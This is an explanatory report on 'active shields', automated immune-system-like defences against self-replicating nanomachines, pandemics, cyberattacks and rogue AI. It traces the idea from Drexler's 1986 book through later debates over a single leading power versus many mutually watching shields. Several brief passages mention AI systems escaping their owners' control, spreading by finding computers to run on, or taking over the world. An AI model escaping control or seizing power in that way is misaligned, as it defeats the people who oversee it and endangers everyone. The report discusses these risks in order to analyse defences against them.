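# Active shields: immune-system models for defending civilization

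## What an active shield is and where the idea came from

An active shield is an automated defence that detects a threat, assesses it and acts against it. The term comes from K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which is about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Drexler, an American engineer, feared that some of these machines might copy themselves without limit, by accident or by design. He wanted a defence that could hunt them down much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Other writers have since applied the idea to pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their owners' control.

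### Why self-copying threats are different

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself from its surroundings, as yeast does in bread dough. Viruses and computer worms are also replicators, as would be the molecule-sized machines that worried Drexler. Because every copy makes more copies, the population grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. For yeast in good conditions, the doubling time is a couple of hours.

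A population that starts with N members and doubles every T days has N × 2^(t/T) members after t days. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, twenty by a million, and thirty by a billion. Suppose one person catches a new infection and cases double every three days, with nothing slowing the spread. After 60 days, about a million people have been infected, roughly one in 8,000 worldwide. Everyone else would be infected within the next 39 days. Real epidemics slow down well before that, because fewer people remain to infect and people start to avoid each other, so the calculation describes only the early growth, which is when a defender has to act.

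The size of the initial release hardly matters in this example, since an attacker who starts by infecting a thousand people instead of one gains only 30 days. Delay in responding matters a great deal, because the number of cases doubles every three days. The response window is the time between when a defender could first detect a threat and when the defender could last stop it. If doctors notice the infection at about a thousand cases, and health services can contain it up to a million, they have 30 days. If the doubling time were half as long, they would have 15.

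Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, that people have always lived among replicators, from horses down to bacteria, viruses and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease). Industry depends on replicators too, for example to brew beer. Freitas and Merkle conclude that humanity has managed the trade-off between risk and reward so far and has every reason to expect that it will continue to. The record is less reassuring than they suggest, because it consists almost entirely of replicators that evolved rather than ones that an intelligent enemy built to spread.

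### Walls, shields and the price of defence

The simplest defence is a wall, a barrier that treats everyone alike. A locked front door is one. It works even against a burglar nobody has heard of, but it is no use once he is inside. An email spam filter is a small active shield. It examines each message, estimates whether it is junk and moves the junk out of the way. It can deal with junk that has already arrived, but only if it recognizes it as junk. Walls are one kind of passive protection, which works without recognizing threats. Good ventilation is another, since it removes known and unknown viruses from indoor air equally well.

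The value of either kind of defence depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker spends. Graffiti favours offence because a can of spray paint costs much less than cleaning a brick wall. Replicators can shift the balance further towards offence, because the attacker has to build only the first copy, which then multiplies, while a defender who treats copies by hand must deal with every one. This is why proposals for active shields nearly always automate the response, and why Drexler wanted to build the shield's own hardware with replicators.

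A defender can also arrange defences in layers, so that each catches some of what the others miss. A car has brakes, then seat belts, then airbags. How much layering helps depends on how independently the layers fail. If three layers each stop nine threats in ten and fail independently, one threat in a thousand gets through. If they all share the same blind spot, one in ten may get through.

Decentralized defence spreads the work among many defenders that can each function without the others. Household smoke alarms are an example. If one alarm's battery goes flat, the other houses on the street are still protected, and nobody can switch off every alarm at once. The drawback is that an alarm in one house doesn't warn the neighbours.

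### Drexler's proposal

Drexler arrived at the active shield by a process of elimination in chapter 11 of his book. He assumed that engineers would one day develop assemblers, molecular machines that could build molecules to order and copy themselves. He called whichever power built them first the leading force. He thought the leading force could easily keep its own replicators harmless. Designers could add a counter that stopped copying after a fixed number of generations, or make the machines depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also prevent the machines from mutating and evolving by adding spare copies of the instructions and repair mechanisms.

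Theft and independent invention were harder to prevent, because the leading force would face intelligent opponents. Drexler suggested giving the public limited assemblers, which could make only what they were programmed to make, so that few people would have a reason to develop their own. Researchers would get sealed, thumb-sized laboratories, each with a workspace no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors and a tiny incendiary charge would surround the workspace, and the charge would destroy the contents if anyone tried to break in. The leading force might also destroy the records of how it built the first assemblers.

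He acknowledged that all of this only buys time. Stopping independent development for good would take policing on a totalitarian scale, which he judged "roughly as dangerous as the disease", so people would have to learn to live alongside replicators they could not trust. He considered hiding behind a wall or moving far away brittle, since a single breach could bring disaster and no fixed wall would hold against large-scale organized malice.

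The remaining option was a defence that moves. Drexler thought engineers could build nanomachines that behave somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every sort. He called an automated defence of this kind an active shield "to distinguish it from a fixed wall". The comparison was about what the machines would do, and he did not claim that it showed how to build them. He wrote that an ordinary engineering system has to survive nature and clumsy users, whereas a shield has to survive whatever intelligent enemies can design. He therefore proposed to develop shields through a contest, in which engineers and hobbyists would pit threats against shields inside the sealed laboratories. The winning shields would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space. He admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately, and based his confidence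 on the successes of living defences.

Chapter 12 applies the same term to a quite different machine. When the book came out in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over American plans to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Drexler objected that almost any system able to destroy missiles could also destroy the other side's defences, or stop it from putting defences into space. He proposed a system that would sense a mass launch, assess whether it looked like a first strike and attack the missiles. It would fire only at large groups of missiles, whichever side launched them. Once in place, it would operate without daily orders from generals and, like a mountain range or a sea, would obstruct whoever attacked. He left open whether anyone could build it before assemblers arrived.

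Such a system is neutral only because of its firing rule. If its builder could secretly change that rule, the builder would have a weapon again, so Drexler suggested that other countries inspect the key designs, components and production steps.

Chapter 11 defines an active shield by how it works, as an automated defence rather than a wall. Chapter 12 adds a condition about harm, defining it as "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening". A machine could easily meet the first definition and fail the second, and much of the later dispute is about whether any real shield could meet both. This report uses the first definition, which leaves open whether a shield threatens anyone.

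Drexler's website for *Engines of Creation* offered the full text for free, along with a list of the printed editions.

### The idea after 1986

Fear of runaway machines was older than Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle find it in every decade from the 1910s on, and they quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted self-reproducing machines and warned that unwise use of them would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler paired the fear with a defence. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded the year the book came out, aimed to promote the benefits of the new technologies and work on strategies against their misuse.

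In the worst case, self-copying nanorobots convert living matter into more of themselves until little else is left. Most people know this scenario as "grey goo". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses the more sober term "global ecophagy", roughly "eating the environment". Later writers have calculated how fast it could happen.

Active shields drew doubts early. Brown (1999), in the mailing-list post *RE: Major Technologies*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calling them "a pipe dream". Yudkowsky granted that shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but he expected them to lose every time against replicators that a military had designed to kill. The subject has been divided between accident and attack ever since, and the first organized response dealt mainly with accident. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute and its allies drew up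 guidelines for developers, which Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft them, reproduce. The guidelines say that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment, that their instructions should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint, and that they should leave audit trails and carry termination dates. A hostile company could ignore all of these rules.

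The debate reached the United States Congress in 2003. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, whose subjects were to include self-replicating machines, their release into nature and "the development of defensive technologies". The final law kept only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing, a change Freitas and Merkle regretted. In 2006 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that built-in safeguards would not remove the threat. He wrote that a "nanotechnology immune system" would have to be in place beforehand and catch even stealthy replication at very low concentrations.

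By the early 2020s the Foresight Institute had returned to the idea with a different main concern. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, weighs two dangers. Cheap technology may let a few people kill everyone, and a government strong enough to prevent that may itself become the catastrophe. The chapter proposes a multipolar shield, a set of shields under different owners, each able to detect and restrain any other that misbehaves. It calls the level of surveillance this requires appalling and admits to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

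Since late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted d/acc, a programme for speeding up technologies that defend people rather than harm them and that spread power rather than concentrate it. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In an essay on d/acc one year on, Buterin (2025) counted open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air among its successes. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) introduced a November 2024 summit that also covered computer security and decentralized AI. Little of this is an active shield in Drexler's sense. Clean air, for example, protects people without detecting threats or making judgments, and part of its appeal is that nobody can use it against anyone.

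In 2025 and 2026, the immune-system analogy reappeared in proposals for defending against rogue AI. Drexler had already suggested in chapter 11 that "AI systems can control AI systems", though he was thinking of assemblers and the machines that design them. When the replicator is a program, its doubling time depends on how quickly it can find another computer to run on, rather than on chemistry.

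As of October 2026, nobody has built a general active shield. Narrow ones, which each handle one kind of threat in one setting, are common. Examples include antivirus software and missile batteries that, before firing, calculate whether an incoming rocket will land on a town. Nobody has built self-replicating nanomachines like those Drexler described either, and the Foresight Institute's chapter describes that level of nanotechnology as "likely still many years off". The replicators people can engineer today are either software or modified microbes and viruses, which rely on the machinery of living cells.

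There are three main views on what to build. One is that the leading power should build a shield while it still has the lead. Another is that there should be many shields under different owners, each monitoring the others. The third is that no one should build an active shield, and that we should rely on passive protection and restraint instead. Supporters of these views disagree on seven points: whether a shield can respond faster than a replicator spreads, how well the immune system works as a model, how often a shield would attack innocent targets, who would control it, whether adversaries would learn to evade it, whether it could be ready before the threat arrives, and what AI changes.

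## The case for a shield built by the leading power

Drexler argued that no oppressive state must be allowed to get assemblers first, and that the democracies should hold the lead and use it to build a shield. Assemblers that copy themselves could become abundant within days, and engineers could design weapons in advance for them to build. He therefore expected the first government with assemblers to gain a decisive military force almost overnight. He also expected assemblers, combined with advanced AI, to free governments from needing workers, soldiers or administrators, in which case a state that existed to exploit its people might kill them.

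### The alternatives he rejected

In chapter 12 Drexler argued that personal restraint fails because other researchers carry on, and that a ban in one country or alliance lets someone else take the lead. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons and relying on popular resistance, since a bomb cannot occupy territory or govern people. Nanomachines and AI could do both, so a country that renounced them would have no way to resist.

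He found a verified worldwide ban more promising but still unworkable. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which gives negotiators something definite to prohibit, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, through small steps that are each useful in medicine, trade or war. Inspectors would also struggle to find microscopic machines or software, and could never rule out a breakthrough by a hacker in a basement. That last worry assumes that the dangerous work can be done on a small scale. Where a project needs a large plant, as uranium enrichment does, inspectors have much more evidence to look for.

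He thought imposing a ban by force would be worse. The conqueror would have to occupy nuclear-armed rivals, hold back its own research and watch the whole world forever. If its surveillance lapsed, a threat would emerge in secret after the conqueror had stopped all open work on shields.

A balance of power had kept some peace for four decades, during which a country could be several years behind in technology and still hold its own. With replicators or advanced AI, Drexler thought, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He seriously considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet bloc, which he thought would be at least as easy to negotiate as arms control. But equal strength does not bring stability. If two frightened gunmen have their weapons drawn, the one who shoots first wins. Parity between governments also would not protect anyone from hobbyists or accidents.

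He also opposed an all-out secret programme, because Soviet intelligence would notice it, suspect a decisive weapon and perhaps favour attacking while there was still time. His own plan combined parts of several of these strategies. The democracies would keep a large enough lead to avoid panic, selectively delay the most dangerous steps, and build the shield through institutions as open as the work allowed. They would invite the Soviet Union to take part, and go ahead without it if necessary.

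### Why he expected the shield to win

Drexler drew his evidence that defence can work from living things and institutions. Cells cut up invading viruses with enzymes, white blood cells fight bacteria, police restrain criminals and courts restrain other institutions. Drexler took the variety of these examples as a sign that successful defence rests on general principles. Defenders fight on home ground, where they have prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. Once a body recognizes a germ, it can turn all its resources against the germ.

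These examples show only that defence sometimes succeeds, and he granted that failures were common. He also thought a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The advantage of home ground is therefore not enough, and the argument depends mostly on the builder's lead.

The lead helps partly by limiting the resources an attacker could use. Drexler expected the leading force to use its strength, if necessary, to prevent any opponent from catching up. The shield would then face only what plotters could gather in secret inside the protected territory, rather than "the resources of half a continent".

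The lead also gives the leading power more time to design a shield. Suppose automated engineering systems work a million times faster than human engineers. In one year, they would do the equivalent of a million years of engineering, which Drexler thought might be enough to build a reliable shield against every physically possible threat. At that speed, a rival who acquired an identical system one day later would start about 2,700 years of design work behind.

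The calculation applies only to thinking, though, and a shield also needs testing. In the space trials that Drexler wanted, plants would grow and weather would change at their ordinary speed. If a proper trial lasts a year, a one-year lead leaves time for only one trial, however many designs the computers produce. Experiments on molecular machines could go much faster in laboratories no wider than a hair, but those laboratories would be too small to hold an ecosystem.

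### How the leader would stretch its lead

Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories were meant to make the lead last longer. A sealed laboratory would let information out but not matter. The user would plug it into a home computer, see what looked like a simulation of molecules on the screen and steer a simulated arm with a joystick, while a real arm inside the device copied each movement. Breaking in would set off an incendiary charge that would burn in a fraction of a second, almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, and a thick diamond shell would contain the pressure.

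After a public safety review, engineers would program limited assemblers to make the useful designs for everyone. Drexler thought this would ease the moral pressure to release unrestricted assemblers, because people would already have cheap houses and machines to repair their cells. It would also set a whole society to work on defences before some independent group built something dangerous.

Drexler modeled the contests between threats and shields on EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. The competitors, including automated design systems, would look for the minimum a shield needs to win reliably.

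The contests would also train attackers. If information can leave, the blueprint of the most dangerous replicator devised in a contest can leave too. Its designer would then need only an unrestricted assembler to build it, and Drexler himself expected independent groups to develop assemblers eventually.

### Protecting without threatening

Drexler's missile shield would fire only at massive launches from either side, so it could not blockade space or favour the country that built it. He suggested that the democracies could either build it alone and let other countries inspect it, or build it jointly with their opponents. In either case he thought they could limit the technology they gave away, since an inspector can learn what a machine does without learning how to make one. He acknowledged that a ban on space weapons might be the best way to reduce near-term risks.

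A shield against replicators would have no signal as unmistakable as a thousand missiles launched at once, which would never be innocent. It would have to search everywhere, including inside other countries, for objects too small to see, and many of the tiny machines it found would be legitimate.

The two chapters are also hard to reconcile. In chapter 11 the leading force keeps its opponents from catching up, while in chapter 12 it reassures them by not threatening "any government's control over its own territory". If the leader respects borders, a hostile state can arm itself with half a continent's resources, and the shield loses the advantage that was supposed to make it reliable. Crossing borders to stop that would threaten everyone else, whatever rule governs when the shield fires.

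### Kurzweil's immune system

Kurzweil distrusted built-in safeguards because he thought an enemy could easily remove them. Ralph Merkle had proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure server. Kurzweil objected in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that an enemy could alter the design so that each machine kept the instructions and passed them on, and could enlarge the memory if designers had made it too small to hold them all. He compared encryption with the copy protection on music files, which people had broken easily.

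Kurzweil also described a two-stage attack. Replicators would first spread for several weeks while using only about one in every thousand trillion of the carbon atoms in living things. They would then multiply wherever they were, and about 50 doublings would consume the rest. At 100 seconds per doubling, a minimum he took from Robert Freitas, that would take about an hour and a half, so defenders sent from far away would arrive too late.

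Freitas thought the world could prepare without self-copying factories or defenders. He proposed a comprehensive surveillance system and factories, stationed in advance, that could make large numbers of defenders in response to a specific threat. Kurzweil agreed that this would be enough in the early stages, but he expected that defenders would need to multiply on the spot once advanced AI had filled the world with many kinds of nanomachines. He noted that evolution had arrived at the same solution. He wanted the Foresight Institute's guideline against machines that can replicate in nature to make an exception for these defenders.

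That exception would deliberately release the most feared kind of machine into the environment. Everyone's safety would then depend partly on restraints inside the defenders, and Kurzweil had just argued that a clever enemy can get around such restraints. To the related worry that the defenders might attack the world they protect, he replied that nobody would give up their own immune system for fear of autoimmune disease.

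Kurzweil's main precedent was the defence against computer viruses, which he called largely effective. A mostly unregulated industry built it without an overall plan, by responding to new viruses as they appeared. He expected a defence against nanomachines to develop in the same way, even without explicit efforts to create one. If he was right, a shield might not need a leading power. However, he saw no purely technical strategy that would work against hostile AI more intelligent than people.

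### The NanoShield proposal

The Lifeboat Foundation, a private group that promotes defences against threats to human survival, took up the idea in August 2006. According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), the foundation launched NanoShield alongside programmes on biological threats, information and space habitats. Its spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, argued that governments and corporations "only think short term".

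Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote the NanoShield proposal partly in response to Drexler's warning about grey goo and Freitas's own calculations about ecophagy. In its summary of the proposal, the Lifeboat Foundation recommends a separate BioShield against biological weapons and new diseases, which it describes as probably the most immediate danger, ahead of nanomachines.

The Lifeboat Foundation had little money for its shield. In its *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), Van Nedervelde said that the group would not be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. (Utility fog is a hypothetical cloud of tiny robots that link up with one another.) The fund's first goal was to pay for a two-year, $30,000 theoretical study by Freitas. In January 2026 the foundation's website still listed NanoShield as a current programme, at version 0.90.2.13.

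In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas proposed a study of whether runaway nanomachines could work at all. He noted that NanoShield assumes machines can reliably copy themselves at room temperature. His early calculations suggested that the reactions for building diamond structures atom by atom are extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), competing reactions might put atoms in the wrong place.

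A finished machine can survive such errors by carrying spare parts, but a half-built one is more vulnerable because the placement of each atom depends on the atoms placed before it. A microscopic replicator has no room for many parallel production lines or for checking every step, so a few uncorrectable errors could stop it from copying itself. Factories would avoid the problem by refrigerating the small spaces where the reactions happen.

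If Freitas's early results hold up, diamond-based grey goo would be much less of a threat, and NanoShield's task would be easier. But a hostile state with refrigerated factories could still manufacture weapons in bulk.

### How Drexler's emphasis moved

By then Drexler was putting less weight on runaway machines. In February 1999 he took part in the workshop in Monterey, California, that led to the Foresight Institute's guidelines. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, because factories that cannot move or feed on natural materials could do the work. Runaway replicators were physically possible, but nobody could build one with the tools of the time. Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about people deliberately using the technology to make weapons.

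Drexler was still discussing the danger of a miniature arms race when Siegel (2007) interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *The stealth threat*. In 1986 he had written that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict, and his argument for the shield set that case aside and relied on the leading force to prevent it.

It is still unclear whether anyone can build these machines. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organization, about an assessment that found no fundamental problems with his technical analysis of molecular manufacturing. The assessors added that such an analysis could not be conclusive, particularly about how reliable and efficient the machines would be.

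### Whether the leader would be trustworthy

Drexler asked readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" could make policy for the leading force. He defended this assumption by arguing that democratic governments could already blast continents and imprison their citizens, yet remained "fairly tame and stable". He expected more trouble from sloth and incompetence than from evil.

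Drexler also wanted a new institution, the fact forum, based on an idea of the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz. Each side in a technical dispute would list its key facts and face cross-examination in public. A panel acceptable to both sides would then write up what was known and what was still uncertain, without recommending any policy. One question he had in mind was whether a particular shield would be safe and secure.

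Drexler's account of how the idea of a "science court" arose gives reason for doubt. Kantrowitz had recommended that NASA reach the Moon in a vehicle assembled in low orbit from parts carried up by smaller rockets. Nobody answered his arguments, and the report ended up locked in a White House safe. Ford, Carter and Reagan all endorsed a science court as candidates but, according to Drexler, did nothing about it as presidents. If the leading democracy could suppress findings about how to reach the Moon, it might well suppress findings about a shield, which would matter far more to its military.

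The Lifeboat Foundation, the organization behind NanoShield, also argued on its website that one government can't protect the world and that many would have to work together. It accepted that a world government with absolute authority could reduce some risks, but saw in it "a frightening potential for oppression and destruction". It doubted that governments would guard dangerous knowledge, since the United States had published the recipe for the 1918 flu virus online.

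### Whether the lead would last

The closest historical test is the atomic bomb. The United States exploded its first in July 1945 and had a monopoly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, exploded its own. The United States did not use force to keep its monopoly. Drexler could reply that assemblers would give a far greater advantage, and that a leader able to win easily would be more willing to act. But that leader would still have to decide, perhaps within weeks, whether to act against a nuclear-armed rival that had not attacked anyone.

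Secrecy offers little extra protection. Drexler doubted that the democracies could make a major breakthrough in perfect secrecy, because too many people would work on it for too many years. His plan to destroy the records of how the first assemblers were made has a similar weakness, because the people who made them would still remember a good deal.

### Whether the shield could be reliable enough

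Drexler needed a shield that almost never fails, but living defences have not been shown to be that reliable. A species can survive when one individual's immune system fails because others are left, but a shield that protects the whole planet has no such backup.

He argued that redundancy can make a system extremely reliable. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, and with ten it lasts over ten million. A reader of the web edition found an error in the arithmetic, and a recalculation gives billions of years for ten cables, which strengthens his point.

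All these figures assume that the cables fail independently. If a storm strong enough to snap every cable comes once a century, the bridge will last about a century, whether it has ten cables or fifteen. For this reason, Drexler recommended building parts to different designs so that they would not share a fatal flaw. He cited researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had several programmers solve the same problem separately and let their programs vote on the answer. A single leading power could also commission rival designs for its shield, but the designers would probably share much of their data, their tools and their assumptions about the enemy.

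## The case for many shields that watch one another

A shield built by one leading power protects people only if that power keeps its lead, chooses well and stays honest afterwards. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann doubted that anyone could count on this, and looked for defences that would still work if some of the defenders turned bad. Their paper came out of the Foresight Institute, whose book *Gaming the Future* makes the same argument and describes the design more fully.

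### Two traps

The first trap is that weapons become so cheap that a few people can kill everyone. Gene editing with CRISPR was a research breakthrough not long ago, and students now do it routinely. The Foresight Institute expects that people may eventually be able to print deadly proteins or cells at home. Weapons also spread when people copy them. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated computer worms of its time. Once experts had worked out how it functioned, attackers who could never have written it reused its methods.

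The second trap is the obvious remedy, a central protector. To stop every small group, a world government would have to monitor everyone who handles dangerous technology and be able to strike quickly anywhere. The Foresight Institute expects such a position to attract the people who most want power. If honest people took it first, others would try to blackmail them. Good intentions do not remove the danger. Google's employees believed they were doing no evil, yet they gathered so much private information in one place that a foreign state hacked it and the American government demanded parts of it.

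The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government could ruin itself and take civilization with it, whereas today, if one country ruins itself, others can take its place. He compares a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To reach 83, that person needs a thousand safe months in a row. *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, adds that a world government might also decay, forbid the settlement of space, or pursue bad values competently.

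Readers on Overcoming Bias objected that governments have checks on self-destruction, since a suicidal mood would have to last through several elections, and that wars between countries are more likely to kill everyone. If a world government destroyed itself at the individual suicide rate of about 13 per 100,000 each year, as one reader supposed, it would have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving ten thousand years.

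A rate borrowed from individuals is weak evidence about governments, but it can illustrate the effect of dividing power. Suppose five independent governments each have a 1.3% chance of destroying themselves in a century. If each can destroy only itself, the chance that all five do so in the same century is less than one in a billion. If any one of them can destroy the others too, the chance that all five are destroyed is about 6.3%, nearly five times the risk with a single government. Dividing power is therefore safer only if no part can destroy the rest.

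Rivals may also shorten the life of a tyranny. A contributor to the economics website Econlib (2005) argued that totalitarian states have to let their future leaders see something of the free world to avoid falling dangerously behind it, and that what these people see demoralizes them. Under a totalitarian world government, future leaders would have no free world to see.

Others think the fear of government goes too far. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, a speaker argued that even Stalin's worst excesses harmed the average person less than living without a government does in Somalia. This is a good argument for having some protector, but a weaker one against many shields, because Peterson, Miller and Duettmann do not propose doing without a protector.

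### How the network would restrain its members

Peterson and colleagues want the shields together to hold a monopoly on force, as a government does, without any single owner holding it. If one shield broke the rules, the others would act against it at once, while the trouble was still small. The Foresight Institute wants the members to suspect one another by design, so that nobody has to assume any particular shield is incorruptible. Its nearest existing model is the mutual defence pact, in which several countries promise to act together against whichever country misbehaves.

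The institute requires three features of such a network. The first is monitoring that protects privacy, which is the hardest of them.

The second is designing ahead. Defenders have to know what to look for, and engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced molecular machines long before anyone can build them, which gives defenders time to study the threats and design against them in public. For diseases, the institute likes the writer Robert Reid's proposal that scientists around the world use their local knowledge to draw up something like a weather map of dangerous pathogens.

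Even a well-designed network acts only on what its sensors report, and some of the sensors will belong to people who want to deceive it, much as a child might hold a thermometer against a hot lamp to get out of school. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, and they have tried paying people for accurate reports and combining several independent sources. The institute hopes to learn from these experiments but has no solution of its own.

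The third feature is "open arms", under which members publish, jointly test and share the design of the enforcement machinery. The precedent is an American offer to share inventions for preventing unauthorized launches with other nuclear powers, since a rogue launch anywhere endangers everyone. The institute also wants every machine able to kill to carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera. The footage would become public after a delay, perhaps twenty years at first and less later. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse an illegitimate order, a machine will carry it out unless its builders designed it to refuse. Releasing footage after twenty years would do little for the victims, but the prospect might worry a young officer who expects to be alive then.

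### Three ways to watch

Biology and nanotechnology both leave inspectors much less to look for than nuclear weapons do. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus may be one room where a few people use the same equipment as other laboratories. Peterson and colleagues think that catching it would take about as much monitoring as a surveillance state does. They also note that current surveillance has not stopped the illegal drug trade, even though it is large and moves a lot of money. A secret weapons laboratory could use the same hidden channels.

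They compare three ways to organize the watching. In top-down surveillance, the authorities watch everyone and nobody watches the authorities, which tends to lead to abuse. In *The Transparent Society*, David Brin proposed a second way, in which citizens can watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. This might restrain abuse, but it would end privacy. The Foresight Institute notes that it would also be unequal in practice, because some people can afford to analyse far more footage than others.

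The third way, which they prefer, is a network of automated agents that reveal nothing to any human unless someone crosses a tripwire agreed in advance. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which alerts its handler to explosives but reveals nothing else about what is in the bag. Cryptography can do something similar. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a suspect appears in an image. A zero-knowledge proof could let the operator show that a search followed the agreed rules without revealing what it found.

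The main example is ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), developed before 2001. It filtered the data it collected and automatically encrypted it. Analysts could read a person's records only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to serious crime. The NSA cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

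ThinThread makes it plausible that a large agency could build monitoring of this kind, but it is weak evidence that the protections would hold, because the prototype never faced years of pressure from an agency that wanted to see more. Judges might not have helped much, since the court that reviews the NSA's requests approved almost all of them, according to the Foresight Institute. The clearest lesson is about incentives, since the agency could have used either version and chose the more intrusive one.

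Tripwire monitoring may also miss a shield that secretly passes on private information, even if the shields are suspicious of one another. Neighbouring shields can see an attack and respond, but a leak may give them nothing to see. The institute admits that a system built to hide what it observes can also hide what it leaks, so outsiders would need proof of how it works inside, which the institute regards as the hard part of the design.

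### Why secure computers come first

Peterson and colleagues treat computer security as a precondition for everything else. Software would apply a shield's rules, so anyone who took over its computers would control the shield. Spreading ownership would not help much if every owner ran the same operating system, because a single flaw would expose all the shields to attack at once.

Peterson and colleagues think that programmers have known most of the techniques needed to make computers secure since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can access only the files and devices that someone has explicitly given it permission to use. Their best example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Its developers proved its security mathematically, and it withstood a staged attack by professional hackers. A valid proof holds however clever the attacker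 is, so Peterson and colleagues expect that a system made secure today would remain secure against an AI more intelligent than people. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, but a government could have ordered a chip maker to install a hidden way in.

A trustworthy chip seems possible. Engineers could publish the processor's design, prove it secure, and lay it out at random on each reprogrammable chip, so that a saboteur would not know where to hide a trapdoor. But this chip would be at least ten times slower than an ordinary one, and buyers tend to reject security that makes software even 3% slower. The Ethereum network of the time, which no single company controls, was at least ten thousand times slower than this chip.

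Companies therefore live with their weaknesses instead of fixing them. A small firm is a small target, and by the time it becomes a large one, it can afford to pay for the damage. Peterson and colleagues hope to grow secure systems alongside the old ones until people switch over, much as cities improve earthquake safety by requiring owners to reinforce buildings when they renovate. They found several such projects, but none had been widely adopted. If security must come first, the shield has to wait for the software industry to make changes it has resisted for half a century.

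### Why everyone has to switch on together

One reason to make the designs open is that nobody would accept a neighbour's shield without knowing what it was built to do. But people who study an open design for a defence also learn a good deal about weapons. One country could finish early and strike before the others were ready. Even if no country wants to do this, each has reason to fear that another will. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this a Hobbesian trap.

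Peterson and colleagues want the designers to commit publicly, from the start, to a simultaneous release by all parties, which would require the least trust in any one institution. But they doubt this will happen, and they "see no simple answer" to the danger of a first strike. Any country able to build a shield with safeguards could also build one without them, and its rivals would have to be sure it had not done so in secret.

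The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a later chapter of the book, applies the same reasoning to AI. A government that expects a rival's AI to take over the world has a motive to attack first, and the motive is just as strong if the expectation is wrong.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin proposes a different way to reach a similar world. In *My techno-optimism*, the 2023 essay that introduced d/acc, he divided the defensive technologies he wants to speed up into physical, biological, cyber and information defence.

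Buterin argues that decentralized societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a period of war that ends in rule by the strongest. He therefore thinks each part of d/acc needs the others. If people spread power around without favouring defence, someone will eventually pose as their protector and stay in charge permanently. If they favour defence but centralize it, the central authority may itself become a danger. His example is Covid, when governments had funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. If they try to halt technological progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

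His 2025 update includes a story set in 2042, in which a virus several times worse than Covid reaches the reader's city. Software updates let pocket air testers detect it. Volunteers' devices share readings in a form that protects their privacy, and personal AI assistants recommend well-ventilated restaurants. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Because filters already clean most indoor air, these precautions are enough to shrink the outbreak, which ends in two months.

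The testers and assistants work like the sensing half of an active shield, but they only advise people, which avoids most of the problems of enforcement. Advice is enough in the story because people don't want to infect one another. Someone spreading a virus on purpose would ignore the beep, so protection would depend more on the filters.

Buterin's other examples include solar panels and batteries that keep working when the grid fails, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. Like clean air, these would be hard to turn against anybody, but none of them could stop a state or a machine that had already started to attack, which is what the Foresight Institute's network is meant to do best.

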